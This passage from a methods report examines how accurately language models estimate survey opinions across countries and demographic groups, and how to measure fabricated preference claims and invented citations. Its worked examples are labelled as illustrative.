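The questions about Europeans were easier to estimate than those about Africans, since even the equal-shares guess did twice as well on them. Claude Fable 5.2 did almost three times as well on them, but after allowing for how easy they were, the difference between Europe and Africa is small for Claude Fable 5.2 and almost disappears for GPT-6 Astra. The models are still more accurate about Americans. Recall may explain part of this, because the results of these surveys were public before the models were trained. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of memorisation.

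In the newer polls, which no model could have memorised, models have a smaller advantage on American questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 54 people on American questions and 44 on questions from other countries, mostly Britain, Australia and Canada. All these countries have plenty of polls and English-language text, so the comparison can't show how models would do on new questions in Estonia.

The nearest evidence to Estonia comes from Lithuania. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about change at work, their engagement and their performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents and had them answer the same 68 items. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for overall similarity to the human data. A statistical method that used other respondents' answers and no language model scored 0.82, and the profiled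 respondents' real answers scored 0.89.

The models' answers roughly matched real differences between groups, rather than simply repeating stereotypes. When the researchers changed a profile from an employee to a manager, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The models did worse on the connections between answers. The researchers tested seven indirect effects that were absent in people, such as an attitude improving performance by making someone more engaged, and four of them were significant in the synthetic data. A company that used such data to explain why employees prefer something could end up with a reason that the survey of real people doesn't support.

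This study has no matching sample from a country with more data, so it can't show that Lithuania's small language made the models worse. Presenting the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian changed an average answer by only about a quarter of a point on the rating scale. The respondents were between 19 and 62, so the study also didn't test patients over 70.

#### Groups within a country

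Several studies found larger errors for particular groups in the United States. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. Smith also reports that the synthetic respondents made some answers look almost universal. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

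Models made their largest errors on smaller groups in Verasight's tests. In its first study, the model's overall estimates were within four points of the public's answers to common political questions. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, errors averaged ten points for subgroups and could reach 30 for the smallest ones. These errors partly cancelled out in the totals, which hid them.

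Repeating a simulation doesn't reveal such errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study on meat alternatives by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who ran the same survey in three weekly waves with people and with simulations by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulations became better at reproducing their own earlier results than at reproducing people's answers. Asking a second model may not help either. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' test missed by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

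### Whether scarcity explains the errors

Models' errors are often larger where there is less human data, but the lack of data may not be the cause. Small groups can look harder to predict because surveys measure them less precisely. Suppose 60% of a group prefer formal letters and a model predicts exactly that. If a survey includes only 50 members of the group, its result will typically differ from 60% by five to six points, and the difference will be counted as the model's error. With 20 members, the difference will average about nine points. Much of the ten-point error that Verasight reports for subgroups could come from this, depending on how many people were in each one. Bang and colleagues subtracted the expected noise from their group results, so it can't explain why their models did poorly.

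Some groups' views are also further from the average. If 60% of a country supports a policy and a model predicts about 60% for every group, it will be about 20 points too high for a group with 40% support. It would make the same error however much had been written about that group. To separate this effect from that of scarce data, researchers would need to compare groups whose views are equally far from the average but that have different amounts of data.

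Pew's study found that models are less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found the same in every model it tested, while average errors for men and women were similar. On a question about vaccine safety, party was the only characteristic associated with larger errors in all the models. Pollsters question Republicans constantly, and Republicans write as much about politics as anyone, so a leaning from pretraining or later training seems a better explanation than a lack of text about them.

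People also differ in how predictable they are. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) trained a language model on survey answers to predict missing ones. The model did better on strong partisans than on independents, probably because partisans' opinions follow more regular patterns. It also did better on people with more education and income, and worse on racial minorities than on white respondents. It was slightly more accurate on opinions similar to others in its data, which fits the scarcity explanation more directly than the group differences do.

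A model may even fail to use what it has learned about a group. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* examined the calculations inside models and found information about groups' opinions in the middle layers that the models' answers didn't reflect. The researchers traced the loss to the last step, which turns the calculations into words. More survey data might do little to fix this kind of error.

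#### What happens when researchers add data

The most direct way to test the effect of scarce data is to give the same model more human data and see whether it improves. Bang and colleagues did this by putting real results from half of a weekly poll into the prompt, then asking the model about the other half. Averaged over several ways of splitting the polls, Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 31 people to about 50. With only three real results, it rose to 38.

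The kind of data mattered more than the amount. In a test with 206 questions, results from the same survey raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 30 to 54 people, while the previous week's report raised it only to 33 and results from other pollsters in the same week only to 31. The gains were largest when the prompt included a closely related question, such as an approval rating for another politician. For the clinic, asking patients about the tone of one other letter might therefore help more than adding a large survey of Estonian values.

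This is good evidence that missing information limits what models can infer. But the new data went into the prompt, so it doesn't directly test the effect of scarce training data. The questions also came from the same poll, so the examples may have shown the model quirks of that poll's sample as well as what the public thinks.

Training on more data has had mixed results. Suh and colleagues improved predictions for American groups by training on thousands of survey questions about them. Da Silva and colleagues trained models on survey answers from Mexico. This moved the models' average answer for Mexicans closer to the real one but did not improve how the models described differences among Mexicans. The training data consisted of national totals, so it contained no information about those differences.

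#### Counting what a model has learned from

None of these studies measured how much training data the models had about each group. Outsiders can't measure this for Claude or GPT because their developers don't publish the data. Researchers instead estimate it from a country's language, wealth or number of surveys, but each of these also affects how easy its people are to reach and how reliable the human results are.

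Models with public training text offer a way around this problem. Bang and colleagues included one, OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its pretraining text. Researchers could search that text for statements about each group and check whether accuracy rises with the number of statements. But OLMo-3-7B is a small model, and on most of the older surveys outside the United States it did little better than assuming every answer was equally common. A convincing test would need a more accurate open model, so that researchers could detect any drop in accuracy for groups with little data.

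## How to measure fabricated preference claims

Comparing a model's claims with a survey can show that a claim is wrong, but not that the model made it up. To detect fabrication, a test also has to record how the model presents each claim and what evidence the model had for it. The procedure below combines methods from several studies. All its figures about Estonian patients are invented to illustrate the calculations.

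### Choosing questions and recording answers

The researcher first needs human answers that the model can't have seen. The most direct way to get them is to survey the patients and keep the results unpublished until the test is over. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way. It takes large public datasets, picks random combinations of conditions and calculates averages for the people or companies that meet those conditions, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The raw data may be online, but probably nobody has published that particular average. A researcher could similarly use a large Estonian survey to calculate the share of smartphone-owning retired women in small towns who prefer letters to text messages.

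Renda and colleagues kept a combination only if each added condition moved the average by at least 5%. This rule favours distinctive groups, for which the overall average is a worse guess than it would be for groups picked at random. A fair comparison between a model and the overall average should include ordinary groups too.

The next step is to ask each question in several forms. "Which draft would older Estonians prefer?" invites a bare generalisation, "What percentage would prefer each draft?" invites a number, and "Choose a draft for our patients" invites a verdict. Only half the prompts should mention that "there isn't enough evidence" is an acceptable answer, because most users wouldn't think to say so.

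The researcher should settle the wordings and the scoring before seeing any results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* found that these changes can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate, so adjusting a prompt until one score improves may worsen another. The results will apply only to the model, prompt and tools tested, which is why *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends evaluating a specific procedure.

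Each prompt needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular answer is right from the chance that the model will answer the question correctly. Suppose a model picks the formal draft in six runs out of ten, patients do prefer it, and the model gives its confidence as 60% every time. Its confidence exactly matches its overall success rate, but measured against each answer separately, it has an average squared error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), all of which comes from the randomness of its answers. With a single run, the researcher couldn't tell the two measures apart.

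The test then scores each part of the answer separately.

| What to record | How to score it | Needs human answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated shares | Distance from the real shares, compared with simple baselines | Yes |
| Stated range and confidence | How often the range contains the real share, and how wide it is | Yes |
| Abstention | Rate without evidence compared with the rate when evidence is in the prompt | No |
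| Cited surveys | Share that exist and support the claim | No |
| Claims about invented products or groups | Share presented as known | No |

### Distance from the human answers

Total variation distance is a common way to compare two sets of shares. It adds up the gaps between them and divides by two:

distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is the share of people who chose an option, *q* is the model's estimate, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the clinic's patients could choose the formal draft, the chatty draft or "no preference".

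| | Formal | Chatty | No preference | Distance from patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 70 | 55% | 35% | 10% | |
| Model's estimate | 80% | 15% | 5% | 25 points |
| National average for all adults | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5 points |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23 points |

For the model, the gaps are 25, 20 and 5 points, which add up to 50. The distance is half of that, 25 points, so a quarter of the patients would have to change their answers to match the model's estimate.

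Some distance is unavoidable if the human figures come from a sample. If the true shares are 55%, 35% and 10%, a random sample of 100 patients will differ from them by about 5 points on average through chance. The average difference is about 10 points with 25 patients and about 2.5 with 400. The model's distance of 25 points is far more than chance would explain.

The national average misses by only 5 points, so the model did much worse than the simplest baseline. It even did slightly worse than giving every option the same share. On the scale that Hu and colleagues use in SimBench, where 100 is perfect and 0 is as good as equal shares, the score for this question would be

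100 × (1 − 25/23.3) ≈ −7

while the national average would score 79. The published SimBench scores divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split. Ten of the 45 models in that study scored below zero overall. The researchers also compared ways of asking, and found that finished assistants did better when they stated the percentages in words than when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly.

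Baselines matter because a small distance can look more impressive than it is. Da Silva and colleagues used the survey's overall average as the prediction for every demographic group. This was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests. Each test combined a model version, a question and a way of asking it.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone picks 4 on a five-point scale, a model that predicts 5 and a model that predicts 1 are both off by 100 percentage points. For ordered scales, da Silva and colleagues use a measure that accounts for how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. It gives the first model an error of 0.25 and the second 0.75.

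#### Why distance doesn't detect fabrication

A model that made up a survey with exactly the right shares would have a distance of zero, while a model that said it was guessing and gave 80%, 15% and 5% would have a distance of 25 points without fabricating anything.

Over many questions, though, distance is evidence of what a model knows. If, across 200 questions, its estimates for patients over 70 are no more accurate than the national average, it probably has little information specific to that group. Any precise figure about that group that it presents as known then goes beyond its evidence.

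### Differences between groups

Da Silva and colleagues' framework, which they call Population Fidelity, tests whether a model describes the differences between groups correctly. It has three parts:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's for each group.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the groups typically are in the model's answers and in the survey. It is 1 if the typical distance is the same, and 0.5 if the model either halves or doubles it.
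- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances between groups. It is high if the groups that are close together in the survey are also close together in the model's answers. Negative values count as 0.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three parts, so it is zero if any part is zero. The next table applies this to three age groups of equal size and the share of each that prefers the formal draft.

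| | Survey | Model A | Same average for all | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 40% | 43.3% | 60% |
| 40 to 69 | 40% | 60% | 43.3% | 50% |
| 70 and over | 60% | 30% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Accuracy | | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Adaptability | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Structure | | 0 | none | 1 |
| Overall score | | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

Model A gets the national average exactly right and has the right amount of variation between groups, but it assigns that variation to the wrong groups. A test of only the total would miss this error. Structure was the lowest of the three parts in 159 of the study's 164 tests.

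Model B reveals a weakness in the measure because it scores 0.92 despite reversing the age pattern, with the young preferring formality and the old disliking it. The structure score depends only on how far apart the groups are, so a complete reversal still gets the maximum, and the accuracy score lowers the total only a little. An exact reversal is unlikely with the hundreds of groups in the study, but someone who compares only a few groups should also check the direction of each difference.

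*Necessary for What?* includes such a check. It counts a difference between two groups as real if it is at least five percentage points and its 95% range excludes zero, then checks whether a model reproduces, reverses or misses that difference. The study also tested whether models were answering from the demographic label instead of from what they knew about the person. It gave a model one respondent's earlier answers with another respondent's demographic profile, then grouped the model's answers by the profile in the prompt. The differences between groups depended mainly on the label. Swapping labels this way could help identify stereotypes. If changing a patient's stated age from 45 to 75 makes a model predict a preference for formality regardless of the patient's earlier answers, the prediction comes from the age label.

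### Stated ranges and confidence

A model with little information about what patients prefer should give a wide range when estimating the share of patients who prefer an option. To test this, a researcher can ask the model for ranges that each have a 95% chance of containing the true share, then count how often they do. This rate, called coverage, should be about 95% for a well-calibrated model.

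*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More capable models were more accurate, but more reasoning time didn't reliably improve a model's accuracy or how often its ranges contained the true value. In a small follow-up, web search made the results worse overall, so test designers shouldn't assume that a model with a search tool has found good evidence.

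Models may also adjust little to the confidence level requested. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models on order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, and that figure barely changed as the requested confidence varied from 90% to 99.8%.

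Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the truth. The Winkler score, which Epstein and colleagues use, also penalises width:

score = width of the range + (2/*α*) × distance from the truth to the range

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth. For a 95% range, *α* is 0.05, so each point of distance adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better. If 55% of patients prefer the formal draft, four possible ranges score as follows.

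| Range | Contains 55%? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Yes | 10 |
| 40% to 90% | Yes | 50 |
| 0% to 100% | Yes | 100 |
| 75% to 85% | No | 810 |

A model that admits complete ignorance does far better than one that gives a narrow range around the wrong figure.

Researchers can use a method called conformal prediction to widen ranges that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues measure how far known answers fall outside the model's ranges, then widen new ranges by enough to cover 95% of those cases. This brought coverage close to the target in both studies. But the method assumes that the new question resembles the earlier ones, so a correction based on American health statistics might be badly wrong for Estonians' tastes. It also needs at least 19 known answers for a 95% range.

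#### Confidence in a single figure

When a model gives a figure and a percentage for its confidence in it, the researcher has to decide how close the figure must be to the truth to count as right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) counts an answer as right if it is within a set distance of the truth, such as 10 points on a 100-point scale. It then calculates the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident in its estimate of 80% when the truth is 55% scores 0.81 on that question. If it had been 50% confident, it would have scored 0.25.

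Their tests, in which models rated qualities of texts such as politeness, showed that skill at the task and accurate confidence are separate abilities. GPT-5-mini's rankings were the closest to people's, but its confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. A much smaller model ranked the texts less well, but its gap was only 18 points when the researchers calculated confidence from its output probabilities.

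Standard corrections reduced such gaps to a few points, often by making a model's confidence nearly the same for every answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60% is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clinic decide which claims to trust. A report on calibration should therefore also show how much confidence varies and whether it is higher for right answers. Confidence may vary only in coarse steps. Michael and colleagues found that models without step-by-step reasoning gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases.

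Discarding a model's low-confidence answers can increase the error in an estimate. In one example, Wang and colleagues used a model to rate how strongly statements by the US central bank favoured higher interest rates, then estimated how these ratings changed with inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human ratings and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the ratings in which the model was more than 90% confident lowered the model-based estimate to 0.026, further from the human figure.

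### Abstention and invented subjects

Abstaining is useful only if a model does it when evidence is missing and answers when evidence is available. The researcher can test this by asking each question twice, once alone and once with a relevant survey result in the prompt. A model that abstains on 70% of the questions without evidence and 10% of those with it is responding to the evidence. A model that always abstains or always answers would have the same abstention rate in both conditions. Some prompts should contain partly relevant evidence, such as a survey of older Finns when the question is about older people in another country. A good reply would use the survey and mention that it was done in Finland.

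Researchers shouldn't drop abstentions and compare only the remaining answers. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) points out that this may leave the models that are most willing to give confident forecasts. It can also make a cautious model look more accurate than it is. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of Hobor and colleagues' questions, and its typical error on the rest was 16%. With more reasoning, it answered all of them and its typical error rose to 21%, because it no longer skipped the harder questions.

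Technical failures need their own category. In one condition of the same study, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions, but only because it reached its output limit while reasoning and returned nothing. Counting those blanks as abstentions would have made the model appear very willing to admit uncertainty.

#### Questions with no possible evidence

Fabrication is easier to test with products that don't exist, because outsiders can be sure that a model's training data contains no facts about them. Outsiders usually can't search the data to check this for a real group, such as older Estonians. *HalluLens* (2025) asks models to explain invented products, businesses and events, and counts any information they give as a hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) is much larger, with 62,411 non-existent concepts. A judge model decides whether the model abstains in each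 reply or describes the concept as if it existed, without enough caveats.

To test for invented preferences, a researcher could make up a pharmacy chain and ask which of its two reminder services customers prefer, or make up a village and ask what its older residents like. *PhantomBench*'s rule suits these questions better than *HalluLens*'s. The reply "I can't find this chain, but customers generally like short reminders" gives some information but makes no claim about what the chain's customers prefer.

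Invented names can turn out to belong to something real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used made-up people and products to test models' beliefs about what exists, and searched the web for each name to make sure nothing matched. It also included real and fictional entities, both famous and obscure. The clinic's test likewise needs some real but little-known pharmacies, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by rejecting every name it doesn't recognise.

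A good result on invented names is only partly reassuring, because an unfamiliar name is itself a clue that information is missing. "Older Estonians" is a familiar phrase, so a model can easily produce a plausible claim about them.

### Checking cited surveys

If a model cites a survey, the researcher should check first that the survey exists and then that it supports the claim. For academic references, software can do much of the first check. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three scholarly databases. None of the models cited anything unless the prompt called for it, so the clinic's test should include some prompts that ask for sources and some that don't.

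A missing database entry doesn't prove that a source is fake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in scientific papers, found some unmatched references even in papers from before chatbots were common. It treats that earlier rate as the check's error rate and counts only the increase since then as a sign of hallucination. A researcher testing preference claims could run the same check on a list of genuine surveys. If the check misses 20% of those surveys, a model with 25% of its citations unmatched may have invented few of them. The error rate is likely to be high because many opinion polls appear only on pollsters' websites and in news reports.

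Citations to real sources can also contain errors. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that 18% of GPT-4's citations were entirely fabricated and that 24% of the others contained substantial errors. The fabricated citations always named real journals, so a familiar publisher doesn't show that a survey is genuine.

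Asking another model to check the citations is risky. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With web search available, the models averaged only 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The most accurate model reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the valid references. A person who opens the cited survey and looks for the question is slower but much more reliable.

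### Effective human sample size

Bang and colleagues measured how many people's answers a model's estimates were worth. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, calculate a similar number by finding how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleadingly small.

Suppose a model simulates patients and 80% of them choose the formal draft, while the true share is 55%. With 1,000 simulated patients, the method's 95% range runs from about 76% to 84% and misses the truth. With 19, it is wide enough to include 55%, and with 20 it no longer is. The calculation is

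range = 80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) × √(*C*/*k*)

where *k* is the number of simulated patients and *C* widens the range to allow for differences between the model and real people. Here *C* is 2, the value in the researchers' experiments.

Of course, nobody knows the true share for a new question. The researchers therefore use a set of similar questions that people have already answered:

1. For each question, the model simulates many answers.
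2. For each possible *k*, the researchers calculate the range from the first *k* simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average.
3. They choose the largest *k* at which, for it and every smaller number, the range misses the human average on no more than 2.5% of the questions.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human average is an estimate. When a range misses the true share, the human average has about an even chance of falling on the side that reveals the miss.

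Dividing *k* by *C* gives the effective human sample size. If the question in the example were typical, that would be about ten people. Huang and colleagues compare a model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. If a model picked one of 50 hidden people at random and repeated that person's answer, its effective sample size would be roughly 50. Asking it 10,000 times would reveal those 50 people's opinions very precisely but nothing about anyone else's.

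The researchers tested eight models, the newest being GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o had the largest effective sample size, about 58. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate how many pupils would answer correctly, every model had an effective sample size of around 20 or below.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which depended on average squared error. Huang and colleagues' figure depends mostly on a model's worst errors, because the range has to include the human average on nearly every question. A model that is very accurate on most questions but far off on one in twenty would get a low number.

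The method works with any model, but it assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. The difference between opinions and mathematics shows how much this matters, since a sample size calculated on opinions would have produced ranges that were much too narrow for the mathematics questions. It also promises the right coverage only on average over questions, and the guarantee is weak when there are few of them. The guaranteed coverage for a 95% range is about

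95% − √(2/*m*)

where *m* is the number of questions with human answers. With 800 questions, this is 90%. With 50, it is only 75%, although coverage was close to the target in the researchers' experiments. The interpretation as a number of people needs the further assumption that the model behaves like a random sample of the population. If its hidden people were all young Americans, the number would still measure its accuracy on these questions, but it wouldn't describe a cross-section of the public.

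### When human answers are scarce too

Several of these scores need human answers, which are hardest to get for the groups that supplied little training data. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* notes that direct validation is possible only where comparable human data exist. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), companies that simulate consumers need human evidence about the particular target before they can trust the simulation. Otherwise, they have to correct it or give it up.

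The next table shows how many new respondents are needed to detect errors of different sizes. It assumes a random sample, shares near 50%, the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real error. The last column is for claims about the difference between two groups, such as patients over and under 70.

| Error in the model's claim | Respondents for one group | Respondents in each of two groups |
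|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 197 | 393 |
| 25 points | 32 | 63 |

A small survey is therefore enough to find large errors. If a model estimates 80% and the true figure is 55%, a clinic could discover the error by surveying about 30 patients. Checking a claim to within a few percentage points takes a larger survey, and a clinic that could afford one would have little need for the model's estimate. Adding machine judgments and using the human ones to correct them would not greatly reduce the number of respondents needed unless the machine judgments were already accurate.

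It is easier to measure how reliable a model is about a group in general than to check a single claim. Suppose a researcher asks 100 different questions, each to 20 new patients. The typical sampling error for each question is 11 points, which is too large to judge a single claim. But the researcher knows how large that noise should be and can subtract it from the average squared gap between the model and the patients. If the model's typical error is 10 points, this method would give an estimate between about 6 and 13. The 2,000 answers would support a statement such as "this model is usually off by around ten points about our patients", but they would not show whether its claim about first names is correct.

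A researcher may be able to estimate a model's accuracy for a group with no survey from its accuracy for other groups. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions and found that its accuracy was roughly predictable from the demographic group and the question. But the study covered Americans, who are surveyed constantly, and the pattern might not hold for rarely surveyed groups, where it would be most useful.

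The problem could also grow over time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that if companies publish synthetic answers as human data, later models may train on them, and they may also end up in the human results that researchers use for comparison. A model would then score higher for agreeing with earlier models.

The checks on abstention, invented subjects and cited surveys avoid this circularity because they concern evidence rather than what people prefer. If a model cites a survey of older Estonians that never took place, a researcher can establish this without asking any Estonians what they prefer.

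### An experiment that varies the number of raters

Researchers can also avoid the circularity by creating the scarcity on purpose. They can choose a group that is easy to survey, exclude it from a model's training data, and compare the model's claims about the group with the group's real answers. The same experiment can test whether having fewer raters causes more fabrication. The design and its numbers are illustrative.

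The researchers would start with 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, many of them messages written for other people, such as reminders and invitations. They would recruit panels of 10, 100 and 1,000 raters at random from the same pool of adults under 70. Each panel would divide all 10,000 pairs evenly among its raters, so each rater would judge 1,000, 100 or 10 pairs. The researchers would then train one assistant on each panel's judgments, using the same pretrained model and settings.

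Ten people can easily have unusual tastes, so one panel of each size isn't enough. With five panels of each size, the experiment would need 15 assistants and 150,000 judgments. At a minute per judgment, that is 2,500 hours of work, including nearly 17 hours from each member of the smallest panels.

The researchers would then train a second set of assistants with AI feedback. For each panel, they would give a judge model 1,000 of the human judgments as examples and have it label all 10,000 pairs. They would train the second set only on these labels. This would keep the number of comparisons the same and show what happens when a model extends the judgments of a few people.

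All the assistants would then answer 200 questions about what people over 70 prefer, and the researchers would put the same questions to about 800 people of that age. Coders who don't know which assistant wrote an answer would mark whether it presents a preference as known. They would also judge whether its evidence supports the claim, using the same written rules for every assistant. The pretrained model may contain some information about older people, but all the assistants start from the same model, so that information can't by itself explain a difference between panel sizes. As a control, the assistants would also answer questions about the birthdays of obscure people, which the raters' judgments contain no information about.

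The table shows three possible results. Each cell gives the share of answers with an unsupported claim for assistants trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 raters.

| | Preferences of people over 70 | Birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Result A | 45%, 33%, 22% | 30%, 31%, 29% |
| Result B | 34%, 33%, 35% | 30%, 31%, 29% |
| Result C | 45%, 33%, 22% | 42%, 31%, 20% |

The scarcity explanation predicts Result A. With more raters, the assistants invent fewer preferences, but their other inventions don't change. Result B would count against the explanation, because a hundredfold increase in raters would have made no difference. Result C would suggest that small panels make assistants overconfident about everything, and that a lack of information about preferences isn't the main cause.

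The strength of Result B would depend on how much the rate varies among assistants trained on different panels of the same size. If rates typically differ from the average by four percentage points, a comparison of five assistants with five others has a margin of error of about six points. Result B would then rule out a large effect but not one of two or three points. Analysing thousands of answers as if they were independent would make the margin look much smaller than it is, because all the answers from one assistant depend on the same panel.

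Adding raters could also reduce the distance from the real answers without changing the rate of unsupported claims. The assistants would then be more accurate but no better at limiting their claims to what the evidence supports.

With AI feedback, the number of human raters might stop mattering because the AI judge's biases outweigh the raters' examples. If fabrication also rose at every panel size, replacing human labels with AI labels would be a more likely cause than having few raters.

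The researchers could add another panel of 1,000 raters that includes 200 people over 70, to test whether judgments from that group help. They should count only the confident claims that the survey contradicts, because the new judgments may support some of the others. If these errors were as common as with the panels that excluded older people, missing data about the group probably would not explain them.
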